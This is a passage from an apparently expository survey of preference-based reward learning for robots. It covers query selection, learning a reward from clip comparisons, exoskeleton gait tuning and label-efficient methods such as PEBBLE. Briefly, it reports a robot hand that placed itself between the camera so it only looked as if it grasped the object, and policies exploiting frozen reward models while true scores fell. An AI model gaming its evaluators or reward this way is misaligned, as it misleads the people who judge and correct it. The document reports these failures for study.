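Another remedy is to let people answer "about equal". The choice formula then needs a parameter δ for the smallest difference in reward that a person notices. With δ = 1 and two equally good clips, the formula predicts "about equal" 46% of the time and each clip 27% of the time. With this option, identical clips no longer get the top score under volume removal, though information gain still learns faster. Bıyık et al. (2021), the published version of the later paper, found that the extra option helped in simulation even when the program had to learn δ for each user.

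The 2019 paper also gave a bound for information gain like the one for volume removal, but according to the later paper, no such guarantee holds. So the evidence for information gain is mainly experimental.

### Starting from a demonstration

Even well-chosen questions are slow at first, because the program has to search the whole range of possible weights. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, shorten this stage with DemPref, a method that starts from a demonstration. It sets the starting belief to

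belief in w ∝ exp(β w·Φ(demonstration)).

This favours weights under which the demonstration earns a high reward. A small β allows for a clumsy demonstration.

In simulation, one demonstration and ten questions taught the program as much as 30 questions alone on the driving task, 35 on landing a spacecraft and 20 on reaching with a Fetch arm. Three demonstrations were worse than one on the Fetch task, because good demonstrations were harder to give and several poor ones made the program more confident in the wrong weights.

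Palan and colleagues also tried keeping the demonstration as a third option in each question. The person ranks it against two new trajectories, and the top-ranked of the three becomes the third option in the next question. This resembles APRIL's comparison with the best attempt so far. The method helped most when the demonstration was poor. In that case, the program learned more on the driving task from ten of these questions than from 25 ordinary ones.

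In a study on a real Fetch robot, 15 people taught the arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained the robot twice, once by inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations and once by DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. The robot then performed the task in a different layout. Participants judged that the robot did better after DemPref, and they preferred DemPref for future training. After inverse reinforcement learning, the robot often didn't reach for the goal. It had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which stood closer to the arm in one of the new layouts.

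But participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use. Steering the arm from a keyboard was hard, and so was waiting about 45 seconds for the program to generate each question. One person also struggled to understand what a question was about. This study used volume removal, so some questions may have been nearly impossible to answer.

### Which comes first, and when to stop

DemPref collects demonstrations before comparisons. The theorem behind this order holds because a demonstration carries the same information whenever the person gives it, but a program that already has the demonstration can ask about what is still unclear. Bıyık et al. tested this with synthetic teachers on four tasks. Giving the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better than giving it last. Leaving it out did much more harm than giving it last, particularly when there were few questions.

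Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop. The designer assigns each question a penalty, such as one based on the time it takes to answer, and the program subtracts this from the information gain. The program stops when the result is negative for every remaining question. For example, if every penalty is 0.1 bits, it stops when every question is expected to yield less than 0.1 bits. The proof relies on the fact that the answers to several questions together convey, on average, no more information than the sum of what each would convey alone. It treats the later questions as a fixed list, so a program that adapts each question to the previous answer might still gain something by continuing. The designer also has to decide how many bits to subtract for each minute of someone's time.

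The cost can also make questions easier to understand. In simulation, Bıyık and colleagues used a cost that favours pairs of clips that differ mainly in one feature. However, they cite later research in which easy questions misled people into thinking the robot had not understood what it had in fact learned.

### Shorter waits and more flexible rewards

The long waits came from solving a new optimisation problem after every answer. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) instead generates several questions at a time. This shortens the wait, but the program can't use the answer to one question when it chooses the others in the same batch. In experiments on information gain, Bıyık and colleagues searched through 500,000 random questions they had prepared in advance.

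The linear reward was another limitation. If speed is a feature, the sign of its weight determines whether faster or slower is always better. The reward can favour a moderate speed only if the designer adds a feature for it, such as the squared distance from the speed limit. Bıyık et al. point to their separate work on rewards based on a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that can represent curves of many shapes. It estimates each trajectory's reward and how uncertain that estimate is, assuming that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. The program can then choose questions where the estimates are uncertain. The designer still has to choose the features, and it is not clear how to combine this model with demonstrations. The software library APReL collects many of these methods for researchers to try on their own simulated robots.

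### Asking about what the person left unclear

DemPref's starting belief reflects any mistakes in the demonstration. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee across a table, keeping the mug well away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it comes to someone sitting nearby. The program may infer that this distance doesn't matter, and its first questions then serve to correct the mistake.

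*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) corrects the robot's belief before the first question. It builds on an earlier method that uses variation in the demonstrations to find which features the person left unclear. A large language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple on the table. The new starting belief keeps what the demonstrations taught about the laptop, treats all weights for the distance to the person as equally likely, and holds the weight for the apple near zero. Since most of the uncertainty is now about one feature, the information-gain rule selects clips that differ in it. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

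Merker and colleagues tested this on a simulated seven-jointed arm that carried coffee past a laptop or a utensil past a stove. They compared it with the usual method, which also chooses questions by information gain but takes its starting belief directly from the demonstrations. Across 20 combinations of task and unclear features, the corrected belief led to reward scores that averaged 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions on the stove task, when the demonstrations had left two features unclear: how close the utensil came to a person and whether it pointed at them.

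In simulation, when the demonstrations had left one feature unclear, explanations helped over the first few questions, but then the score fell. The synthetic teacher considered only the feature that the explanation named, so its answers did not show how to balance that feature against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

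They also ran a study in which 12 people answered questions about the coffee task, with and without the corrected belief and the explanations. Each improvement helped the robot recover the reward, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But participants did not significantly prefer having them, and some disliked having to focus on one feature when they wanted to balance several.

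The conditions were favourable because the researchers gave the program the correct list of unclear features, which in normal use it would have to work out and might get wrong. They also told participants what the robot should achieve and showed them three good examples, so the study measured how well people could convey a reward they had been given, which may be easier than conveying their own.

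Merker and colleagues compared these participants with 12 people from an earlier study, who had corrected a robot by moving its arm by hand. Answering questions was much less physically demanding, with an average rating of 3.8 against 31.7, but the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

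## Teaching a simulated robot to backflip with 900 comparisons

Sadigh's driving program had only five weights to learn because its designers had already decided which five features of driving mattered. Nobody has such a list for a backflip, so Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to compute a reward directly from what a simulated robot senses and does at each time step.

For the robots, this network had two layers of 64 units. One robot, Hopper, is a single jointed leg with a torso on top. Its simulator reports 11 positions, angles and speeds and accepts three motor commands, so the network has about 5,000 adjustable weights. A thousand answers of at most one bit each can't determine 5,000 weights, so the reward model will be wrong about some behaviour, and much of the method is designed to limit the effect of those errors.

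### Three processes at once

The usual loop runs here as three simultaneous processes. The first trains the policy, a neural network separate from the reward model, on the predicted reward. The second shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips from the robot's latest attempts. The person chooses the left or right clip, or answers "tie" or "can't tell", usually within three to five seconds, and the program discards the "can't tell" answers. The third keeps refitting the reward model to the remaining answers, using the Bradley–Terry loss with an allowance for random mistakes.

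The three processes run at the same time, so the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. A movement that earned a high reward early on may earn a low one later. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose learning algorithms that cope well with a changing reward, and added a small bonus for varied actions to keep the policy exploring.

They also spread the queries unevenly over time. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came at the start and showed behaviour from a policy with random weights. The query rate then fell to half its initial value after two million time steps and to a third after four million. The early labels gave the policy a usable reward to start from, and later ones covered behaviour that appeared only as the policy improved.

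### Three reward models instead of one

The reward model was an *ensemble*, a group of three networks each trained on a different sample of the labels. The program drew each sample at random with replacement, so some labels appeared in it more than once and about 37% did not appear at all. It also held back 37% of the labels from each network to check whether the network was memorising answers. It adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on those labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training labels.

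The policy trains on the average of the three networks' rewards, but comparisons don't determine a reward's offset or scale. Suppose one network gives three moments rewards of −1, 0 and 1, and another gives them 50, 25 and 0. Their averages are 24.5, 12.5 and 0.5, which rank the moments as the second network does only because its numbers are bigger. The program therefore shifts each network's rewards to an average of zero and rescales them to the same spread before combining them. In this example, the two networks' rewards then average to zero for all three moments.

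The ensemble also helps choose queries. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each network predict the person's answer, and keeps the pairs for which the predictions vary most. A pair ranks high if the networks give clip A a 90%, 90% and 10% chance of being preferred, but at the bottom if they all give it 50%, even though the answer is then as hard to predict as possible. This rule avoids the flaw in volume removal, which gave identical clips the top score.

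Calculating disagreement takes little compute, but Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation to the reward model's uncertainty. Three networks are a small sample, and they may all make the same mistake about unlabelled behaviour. Because they would then agree, the program would not prioritise that behaviour for human comparison.

### Eight simulated robots

The main test used eight tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A hopper, a two-legged walker, a swimmer, a cheetah and a four-legged ant each had to travel to the right. An arm had to reach a target, one cart had to balance a single pole, and another had to balance a double pole. Each task already had a hand-written reward, which the researchers hid from the learning program. They used it only to score the results and to run a synthetic teacher that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

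Christiano and colleagues also removed hints about the task. The simulator normally ends an attempt when the robot falls over, which by itself could teach the policy to stay upright. They let the attempt continue and added a penalty for falling to the hidden reward. They also dropped the usual penalty for large motor forces, since a person can't see them in a clip.

Policies trained with 700 human labels, which take a person 35 to 60 minutes, nearly matched those trained on the true reward, although training on a learned reward was generally less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policies did slightly better than with the true reward, possibly because the reward model also assigned reward to movements that usually lead to high reward, which makes learning easier. Christiano and colleagues add that the scale of the rewards or the bonus for varied actions may have caused the difference.

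Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, except on the Ant task, where they did significantly better. The researchers had instructed labellers in writing to prefer a clip in which the robot stood upright, and to compare speed only if both robots or neither did. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less helpful. So the advantage probably came from the researchers' instructions and not from anything the labellers noticed themselves.

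The comparison between people and the synthetic teacher is not very precise. The curves for synthetic labels and the true reward are each an average of five runs, but those for human labels each show a single run. Contractors who didn't know the method provided the human labels for six tasks, and one of the authors provided them for the arm and the cheetah because time was short. On Hopper, progress was uneven because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule.

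The contractors were also given rules for comparing clips. For Hopper, the better clip was the one in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. The eight tasks therefore tested whether people could use comparisons to convey a reward that somebody had already described in words.

The researchers also used the method on seven Atari video games, with images as input and 5,500 human labels per game, but the results were more mixed. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human labels did better than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's score, because people gave credit for getting closer to the cars ahead, while the score rewarded only passing them.

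### The backflip

The backflip had no standard reward. The authors compared 900 pairs of clips of Hopper in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy needed about 70 hours of experience, which the simulator produced much faster than real time. The 1,800 clips, each 1.5 seconds long, total 45 minutes, or about 1% of that experience.

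The team also spent two hours writing a reward by hand:

reward = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05s).

Here b is the speed of backward rotation, h is the robot's height, p is the power its joints put out, and s is its backward speed. The formula produced a backflip, but OpenAI considered it much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons. The formula has no term for landing well, whereas a person comparing clips can take the landing into account without defining it. This comparison only illustrates the difference, because it rests on two short videos judged by the people who made them.

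The cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries. In Enduro, the policy learned from about 1,300 queries to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it.

Evaluators can only judge what they can see. In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the camera and the object, so it only looked as if it was holding the object. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. The reward model had learned correctly from its labels, so more labels of the same kind would not have helped.

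### Why labels must keep coming

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time. On the robot tasks, they ran each version five times with 700 synthetic labels. One version collected all its labels at the start, and its policies sometimes behaved very strangely. In Pong, a simple tennis game, some of these policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

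In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) attribute the problem to the reward model's predictions about behaviour that nobody has judged. While people are still answering queries, they soon see any behaviour that the model scores too highly and can rate it lower.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze the finished reward models from successful runs on nine games and used them to train new policies from scratch. In three of the games, the new policies did much worse than the originals because they learned behaviour that raised the predicted reward while the true score fell. When labelling continued throughout training, such failures were only temporary.

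The reward model can also get worse at scoring bad behaviour. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained the simulated cheetah with a fixed number of synthetic labels but varied how long the policy practised between rounds of labelling. More practice improved the original policy but made the reward model worse at training a new policy from scratch. The researchers suggest that, after long practice, nearly all the labels compare one good run with another, so they give little guidance to a policy that can barely move. Both early and late labels are therefore useful, which supports the decision to collect a quarter of them before training.

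An ensemble may help with this problem too. In a small grid world with two rooms, McKinney and colleagues found that new policies trained on the average of five networks always did at least as well as the original policies. With a single network, some new policies earned almost no reward. Single networks sometimes gave very high rewards to places that appeared in few or no labels, and averaging lowered these rewards. But the grid world is much simpler than controlling a robot, and the researchers did not show that ensembles also prevent the failures on the cheetah.

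### Clips, single frames and scores

When Christiano and colleagues replaced the clips with single time steps, the policies did much worse with the same number of labels. The reward model generally learned more from each clip when clips were longer, but less from each frame. People needed a moment to understand even the shortest clip, and beyond a certain length, their answering time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers aimed for clips just long enough to reach that point.

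A more recent experiment supports this choice. In *LEMUR* (2026), Adikari, Peng and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah with 300 queries to each of two synthetic teachers. Policies trained on single time steps or 35-step segments learned faster at first but soon stopped improving, and those trained on 50-step segments overtook them. Since the number of queries was fixed and a program answered them, the experiment didn't measure the extra time a person would spend watching longer clips.

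Christiano and colleagues also tried replacing the comparisons with scores. The synthetic teacher gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the network learned to predict it. A score contains more information than a choice, but scores worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to roughly its sign, neither type of label was consistently better. People's scores would probably be less consistent than the synthetic teacher's.

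### Does disagreement pick better questions?

On some tasks, choosing queries by disagreement did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice on Atari, and dropped the ensemble because it slowed down updates to the reward model. Adikari and colleagues tried a related rule, choosing the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain. This gave a consistent but modest gain, smaller than the gain from longer segments.

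Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, suggest that the problem is partly due to choosing queries by disagreement. They combined five ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty with several rules for choosing queries, and tested them on 12 simulated tasks with 60 queries each. Information gain, the rule that Bıyık and colleagues had used for linear rewards, was the only rule that did at least as well as random choice with all five ways of estimating uncertainty. Disagreement was still the most common rule for neural reward models in 2026.

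Computing information gain requires averaging over many plausible reward models, and training each one separately is slow. Zhou and Biyik's method instead trains one network briefly on a few labels and finds 200 main directions in which its weights move. It then keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over positions along those directions only, and updates it after each answer. The program can draw 100 reward models from this distribution, and learning takes about a fifth as long as with an ensemble of five networks.

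In most of these tests, a synthetic teacher with a single reward function answered the queries. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd instead, none of the five methods predicted the answers well. They attribute this to differences in taste, which a belief with a single peak can't represent. It is therefore unclear how many queries information gain would save when several people share the labelling, as Christiano's contractors did.

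### What labels and computing cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of training a policy on one Atari game. A day on a rented machine cost about $25, and giving 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were similar, the team concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. They also estimated that they had used about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues but less than ten times as much human time, because their own clips were so short.

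These figures depend on practice that is easy to repeat many times. Language models can also practise this way, and OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* applies the same method to a language model that writes summaries.

Christiano and colleagues didn't use physical robots, which take more time and work to train. At real speed, the 70 hours of backflip practice would fill almost nine eight-hour days, and someone would have to pick the robot up after its falls and repair the damage. The simulator also gave the reward model exact positions and speeds, which a real robot has to estimate from its sensors. Leike and colleagues thought the method would also have to use fewer comparisons than the several hundred to several thousand it needed per task before it could be useful in the real world.

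## Fitting an exoskeleton's walk to its wearer

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that a person wears to help them move. The Atalante, built by Wandercraft, has 12 powered joints and lets people with paralysed legs walk without crutches. Engineers can compute *gaits*, or walking patterns, that keep it upright, but they have no formula for how comfortable a gait is. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, asked wearers to compare gaits instead.

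Comparing exoskeleton gaits takes far more effort than watching two clips, because the wearer has to walk in each gait, and fatigue limits how many they can try. The wearer's body is also part of the moving system, so a gait that suits one person may not suit another, and an observer can't answer for the wearer. Tucker and colleagues measured how much energy the wearers used but could infer nothing about their preferences from it, because the exoskeleton does the walking.

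This problem is easier than the backflip in one respect, because the researchers had already computed a library of stable gaits. The program only has to find the one the wearer likes best, which requires one comfort score per gait and no reinforcement learning.

### Finding a comfortable step length

In the first experiment, the library held 15 gaits, with steps from 8 to 18 cm long. The program, CoSpar, keeps a belief about all 15 comfort scores in the form of a Gaussian process, the model that also allows curved rewards for driving. It assumes that similar gaits feel similar:

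correlation between two scores = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²).

Here d is the difference in step length, and ℓ, which was 3 cm, sets how quickly the correlation falls as d grows. The correlation is 0.95 for steps that differ by 1 cm, 0.61 for 3 cm and almost zero for 10 cm. One answer about a 12 cm step therefore also gives a lot of information about a 13 cm step.

CoSpar chooses the next gait by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a complete set of scores at random from its belief and picking the gait with the highest score. Suppose gait A has an estimated score of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, B has 0.8 with 0.5, and C has 0 with 0.3. If the three scores are independent, B scores higher than A in about 35% of draws, and C scores higher than A in fewer than 0.1%. The wearer will therefore often try B, which might be the best, but hardly ever C. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) point out in *APReL*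 that this rule suits a search for the best behaviour, whereas volume removal and information gain aim to learn the reward itself.

The wearer tries each gait for as long as they like, then says whether it was better or worse than the previous one. CoSpar limits the comparison to these two gaits because people had trouble remembering more. It then updates its estimate of the wearer's preferences, assuming, as Thurstone did, that errors in the wearer's answers follow a bell curve.

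The wearer can also ask for a longer or shorter step, which the program treats as a change of 2 cm, or 1 cm if the wearer asks for a slightly longer or shorter one. Like other corrections, the request counts as a comparison, but the program can give it less weight than an ordinary answer because the wearer hasn't felt the suggested gait. In simulation, suggestions sped up learning in every version of the method the researchers tried.

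Three able-bodied people each completed 20 trials. After only five, CoSpar had narrowed its search to a small range of step lengths. At the end, each person walked in the gaits with the highest, middle and lowest predicted comfort, without knowing which was which, and all three people's rankings matched the predictions. The chance of this happening with random rankings is 1 in 216, but it is fairly easy to tell the best of 15 gaits from the worst.

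### Searching six parameters one line at a time

A gait's comfort depends on more than step length. Six parameters with ten values each give a million possible gaits, so CoSpar would have to update a table of a trillion correlations after every walk. CoSpar is already inconveniently slow with four parameters and unusable with five or more.

*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) solved this with an algorithm called LineCoSpar. In each round, the algorithm draws a line in a random direction through the gait it currently rates highest. Moving along one line might lengthen the step, slow it down and tilt the pelvis. The algorithm considers only evenly spaced gaits on this line, plus those the wearer has already tried or suggested. It chooses among them by Thompson sampling, then uses the wearer's answer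 to update its ratings for the next round. With ten points per line, it has at most 68 gaits to consider in the 30th round, however many parameters there are.

The volunteers were six able-bodied people who had never worn an exoskeleton. The parameters were step length, duration, width and height, and two angles of the pelvis, roll and pitch. Each session took about two hours, half of it setup. After 30 trials, each volunteer compared their predicted favourite with four random gaits, without knowing that the learning phase had ended. Four people preferred the predicted favourite every time, one preferred it three times, and one only once. The total of 20 out of 24 shows that the program usually found a better gait than a random one, but not that it found the best one.

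### Mapping the whole landscape

CoSpar and LineCoSpar learn little about gaits far from the wearer's favourite. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) wanted to find out why people like some gaits and not others, so they set out to estimate comfort for all gaits except those that feel unsafe.

Wearers labeled each gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good", and could also compare it with the previous one. "Very bad" meant the wearer felt unsafe or so uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat the gait. A choice among four labels can carry two bits of information, twice as much as a comparison, but comparisons can distinguish between gaits that share a label.

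The program treats "very bad" as every score below a threshold b. It keeps a gait under consideration only if

estimated score + λ × standard deviation > b.

With b = 0 and λ = 0.45, the value used in the human trials, a gait with an estimated score of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 1 has a sum of 0.15. This is above b, so the program may still try the gait. If answers about similar gaits reduce the standard deviation to 0.5, the sum falls to −0.075 and the program avoids it. Wearers therefore feel some bad gaits early on, which Li and colleagues considered tolerable. A negative λ makes the program more cautious, and in simulation it reduced the number of very bad gaits without worsening predictions about the others. Among the gaits that pass, the program picks the one with the highest information gain.

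| Method | Able-bodied wearers | Parameters | Learning trials per wearer | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSpar | 3 | 1 | 20 | All three blind rankings matched |
| CoSpar, two parameters | 1 of the same 3 | 2, in two pairings | 20 per pairing | Both blind rankings matched |
| LineCoSpar | 6 | 6 | 30 | Favourite won 20 of 24 comparisons |
| ROIAL | 3 | 4 | 30 | Most of the 10 further labels per wearer were within one category |

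ROIAL's result is weaker than it looks, because a prediction of "neutral" counts as within one category whether the wearer's label is "bad", "neutral" or "good". But the program had to learn from noisy labels, and the wearers had tried less than 2% of the 1,750 gaits.

None of these wearers was paralysed, and the researchers expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the search methods work than evidence of which gaits future users will like.

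### Fewer walks for each wearer

Later studies have tried to further reduce the effort that comparisons require of the wearer. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) limited each session to 12 comparisons, based on a pilot study, to avoid fatigue and forgetting. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton in 20 rounds, with 90.7% accuracy in validation. Wearers of this lighter device do much of the walking themselves, so their energy use is informative. It was about 15% lower than in unassisted walking, but that figure doesn't separate the benefit of personal settings from the benefit of any assistance.

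A comfortable setting at one walking speed may also be wrong at another. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, made speed or load an extra input to the Gaussian process, so that answers at one speed inform the estimates for nearby speeds. They reanalysed data from nine healthy adults. With five settings tried at each speed, the ankle estimates were as accurate as if each speed had been learned separately with about eight. For an elbow device under different loads, five settings per load gave the same accuracy as about six with separate learning. In simulation, sharing answers across conditions made the estimates worse when preferences changed abruptly between them. Baek and colleagues have not yet shown that the method helps while someone is wearing the device.

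### One reward for everyone, or one each?

Reusing one person's answers for another person is riskier than reusing them across the same person's walking speeds. In the LineCoSpar study, most wearers liked gaits that use momentum, as ordinary walking does, but Subject 5 preferred gaits that kept the body's weight closer to the point of support. A formula fitted to the other five people's choices predicted only 12.5% of Subject 5's choices, so a shared reward would have been worse than guessing for this wearer. ROIAL's three wearers all disliked gaits with the least pelvic roll and pitch, but they disagreed about the length and duration of steps.

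A separate reward for each person avoids this problem but needs enough answers from each of them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, also object that medical leg exoskeletons in the United States need software validation and clinical evaluation, which would be a heavy burden to repeat for each user's policy. The objection is weaker when personalisation means choosing from a small library, because a manufacturer could test all 15 of CoSpar's gaits in advance, though not a million gaits or a new neural network for each user.

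As a compromise, PREC learns a few rewards, each for a group of similar users. A shared network first learns to describe movements by predicting what happens next, without any labels. PREC then starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's labels. It retrains each model mainly on its own group, giving other users' labels a weight of 5% so that models for small groups still have enough data. After eight rounds of assigning and retraining, it trains one policy per group.

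This can work because choosing between models takes much less data than training one. Suppose one model gives each of a user's 50 labels a 70% probability, and another gives each 60%. The labels are then (0.7/0.6)⁵⁰, or about 2,200, times as probable under the first model, so 50 labels are plenty for choosing between the two.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots, with 30 synthetic teachers who each labelled 50 or 100 segments "good" or "bad". Dividing the teachers into three or five groups, each with its own reward, generally suited them better than one pooled reward or 30 separate ones, on average and for the least satisfied 30%. This largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. But the teachers differed only in how they weighted three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency. Real people may care about other qualities,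 and a person like Subject 5 benefits only if enough others share their taste to form a group.

Users can also share only part of a reward model. *SIRL* (2023) asks people which behaviours are similar rather than which are better, and uses their answers to learn features that suit many users. Each new user then only has to teach the robot how to value those features.

Learning a separate reward for each wearer seems better for the exoskeleton, since 30 trials were usually enough to find a gait that beat random ones. For neural reward models with only 50 to 100 labels per person, the evidence favours sharing across people, though so far that evidence comes only from simulation.

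### Letting people say what they want

Even 30 comparisons may be too many for some users. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a mobile robot fetching items for a meal. The researchers wanted to know how fast the robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should announce what it was doing.

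Comparing every pair of options would have taken 153 queries. Participants had answered about 41 when the researchers stopped the session after 30 minutes to prevent exhaustion. Commenting freely on the videos took just over six minutes on average, and participants found it much less tiring.

A large language model interpreted each comment using a standard framework from occupational therapy, which helps separate physical needs from feelings such as fear. It then wrote rules with a default and exceptions, such as keeping a medium distance but staying further away when approaching from the person's side. It turned the rules into decision trees that a person can read and check. The system repeated the process ten times, and a second language model chose the version with the fewest structural errors. Three occupational therapists judged the resulting behaviour safe and faithful to what the participants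 had said.

The study shows that exhaustive comparison is impractical for these users, but it did not test a program that selects its queries. A plain questionnaire took about four minutes, less time than free comments, and was not much more demanding. Shankar and colleagues argue that someone would have to rewrite the questionnaire for every new task. They did not test whether the robot behaved better after comments than after the questionnaire. Every participant could speak or type.

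### A new style without forgetting the task

Many users will receive a robot that already does its job and only want it done differently. Continuing to train its reward model on the new user's labels can make the model forget the original task, which Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) call catastrophic reward forgetting in *FLoRA*. They took a simulated arm that could close a drawer and retrained its reward model on 200 synthetic labels favouring an approach from the right. The retrained model gave high rewards to only a narrow set of movements from that side. A robot trained with it avoids the left but may push the table instead of the drawer.

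The cause is that the new labels cover only a small part of what the robot can do. They say which side is better, but little about why the drawer has to close, and retraining can change any weight in the network. FLoRA therefore freezes the original weights W and adds a small correction:

new weights = W + BA.

For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 entries. B is 256 by 16 and A is 16 by 256, so the correction has only 8,192. B starts at zero, so training begins with the original reward.

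With 200 labels on the drawer task, FLoRA preserved more of the original reward than ordinary retraining (an average score of 3,576 against 2,971) but followed the new style less well. With 400 labels, it did better on both. The scores varied widely between runs, so the 200-label result is uncertain.

Marta and colleagues also trained Spot, a four-legged robot, to stay on one side of the person it was following. Over 20 attempts, it followed the person successfully 65% of the time with FLoRA and 10% with ordinary retraining. With SURF, an earlier method for learning from few labels, the robot succeeded 75% of the time but nearly collided with the person in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% with FLoRA. A program answered the queries in these tests too, so they show that the robot can change its style and still do its task, but not that a real user would be happy with the result.

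A small correction may also not be enough if the user wants something very different. *PrefPI* (2026) aims to produce behaviour that the original policy cannot. The user picks the better attempts from a batch, the program shifts the policy towards them, and the updated policy generates the next batch.

Reusing labels from other tasks can also spare the new user effort. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains a model to recognise a preference in labelled examples of one task, then uses it to label demonstrations of another. In simulation, 96.4% of these labels were correct. The robot followed the requested preference 24.4 percentage points more often than after ordinary retraining, and succeeded at the task about as often. The method works only for preferences on a predefined list, and the demonstrations of the new task must already include the behaviour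 the user wants.

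## PEBBLE and the effort to use fewer human labels

Borrowing labels from other people or tasks only helps if someone has already supplied them. For a new task, Christiano and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of labels, partly because their learning algorithms used each batch of experience briefly and then discarded it. The robots therefore needed a lot of new practice, and the reward model needed labels to keep up with it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept the neural reward model and the short clips, but changed how the robot behaves before the first query and what the program does with old experience.

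### Exploring before the first query

A robot with a random policy mostly twitches or falls over. Two clips of twitching look much the same, so comparing them teaches the reward model little about walking. PEBBLE therefore starts with 10,000 time steps of exploration, without any labels. During this stage, the robot earns a temporary reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

exploration reward = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states).

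Before asking for labels, PEBBLE has the robot explore, using a reward that grows with the distance from the robot's current state to the kth-nearest stored state. The nearest stored state is a poor measure of novelty because it is often the one from a moment earlier, which is close even when the robot is somewhere new. If k is 5, the reward is high only when at most four stored states are close. After this exploration, the first queries can show movements that differ enough for a person to prefer one.

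PEBBLE's unsupervised pretraining seems to help walking robots more than robot arms. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) found that it made little difference on manipulation tasks. They suggest that a simulated cheetah can quickly try much of what its body can do, whereas an arm has to reach an object and move it before it does anything relevant to the task.

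### Scoring old experience again

PEBBLE trains its policy with an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from steps that earlier policies collected. It stores each step's state, action, next state and reward, and reuses this data many times. However, the stored rewards go out of date because the model that produces them keeps changing.

Suppose a robot arm is learning to pick up a fork. Early labels compare only clips of reaching, so the reward model gives hovering above the fork a reward of 0.9. Later labels favour clips of the arm grasping it, and the reward for hovering drops to 0.2. The store now holds the same movement with both rewards, and a policy trained on the mixture will value hovering too highly. PEBBLE avoids this by rescoring all the stored steps whenever the reward model changes.

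Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by using *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's experience. That experience always has up-to-date rewards, but the robot has to practise again after each change to the policy.

In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) consider PEBBLE's main limitation to be the computation needed to rescore the whole store. Rescoring takes none of the person's time, though. Hejna and Sadigh's program reduces the computation by rescoring only the steps it draws for each training update.

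### What PEBBLE learned, and from whom

Most of the evidence comes from a synthetic teacher. Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with a version of the 2017 method that used a newer on-policy algorithm. On a simulated cheetah, two-legged walker and four-legged robot, PEBBLE needed 1,400 labels to match its own off-policy algorithm trained on the true reward. The 2017 method did not match its own algorithm trained that way, with up to 2,100 labels.

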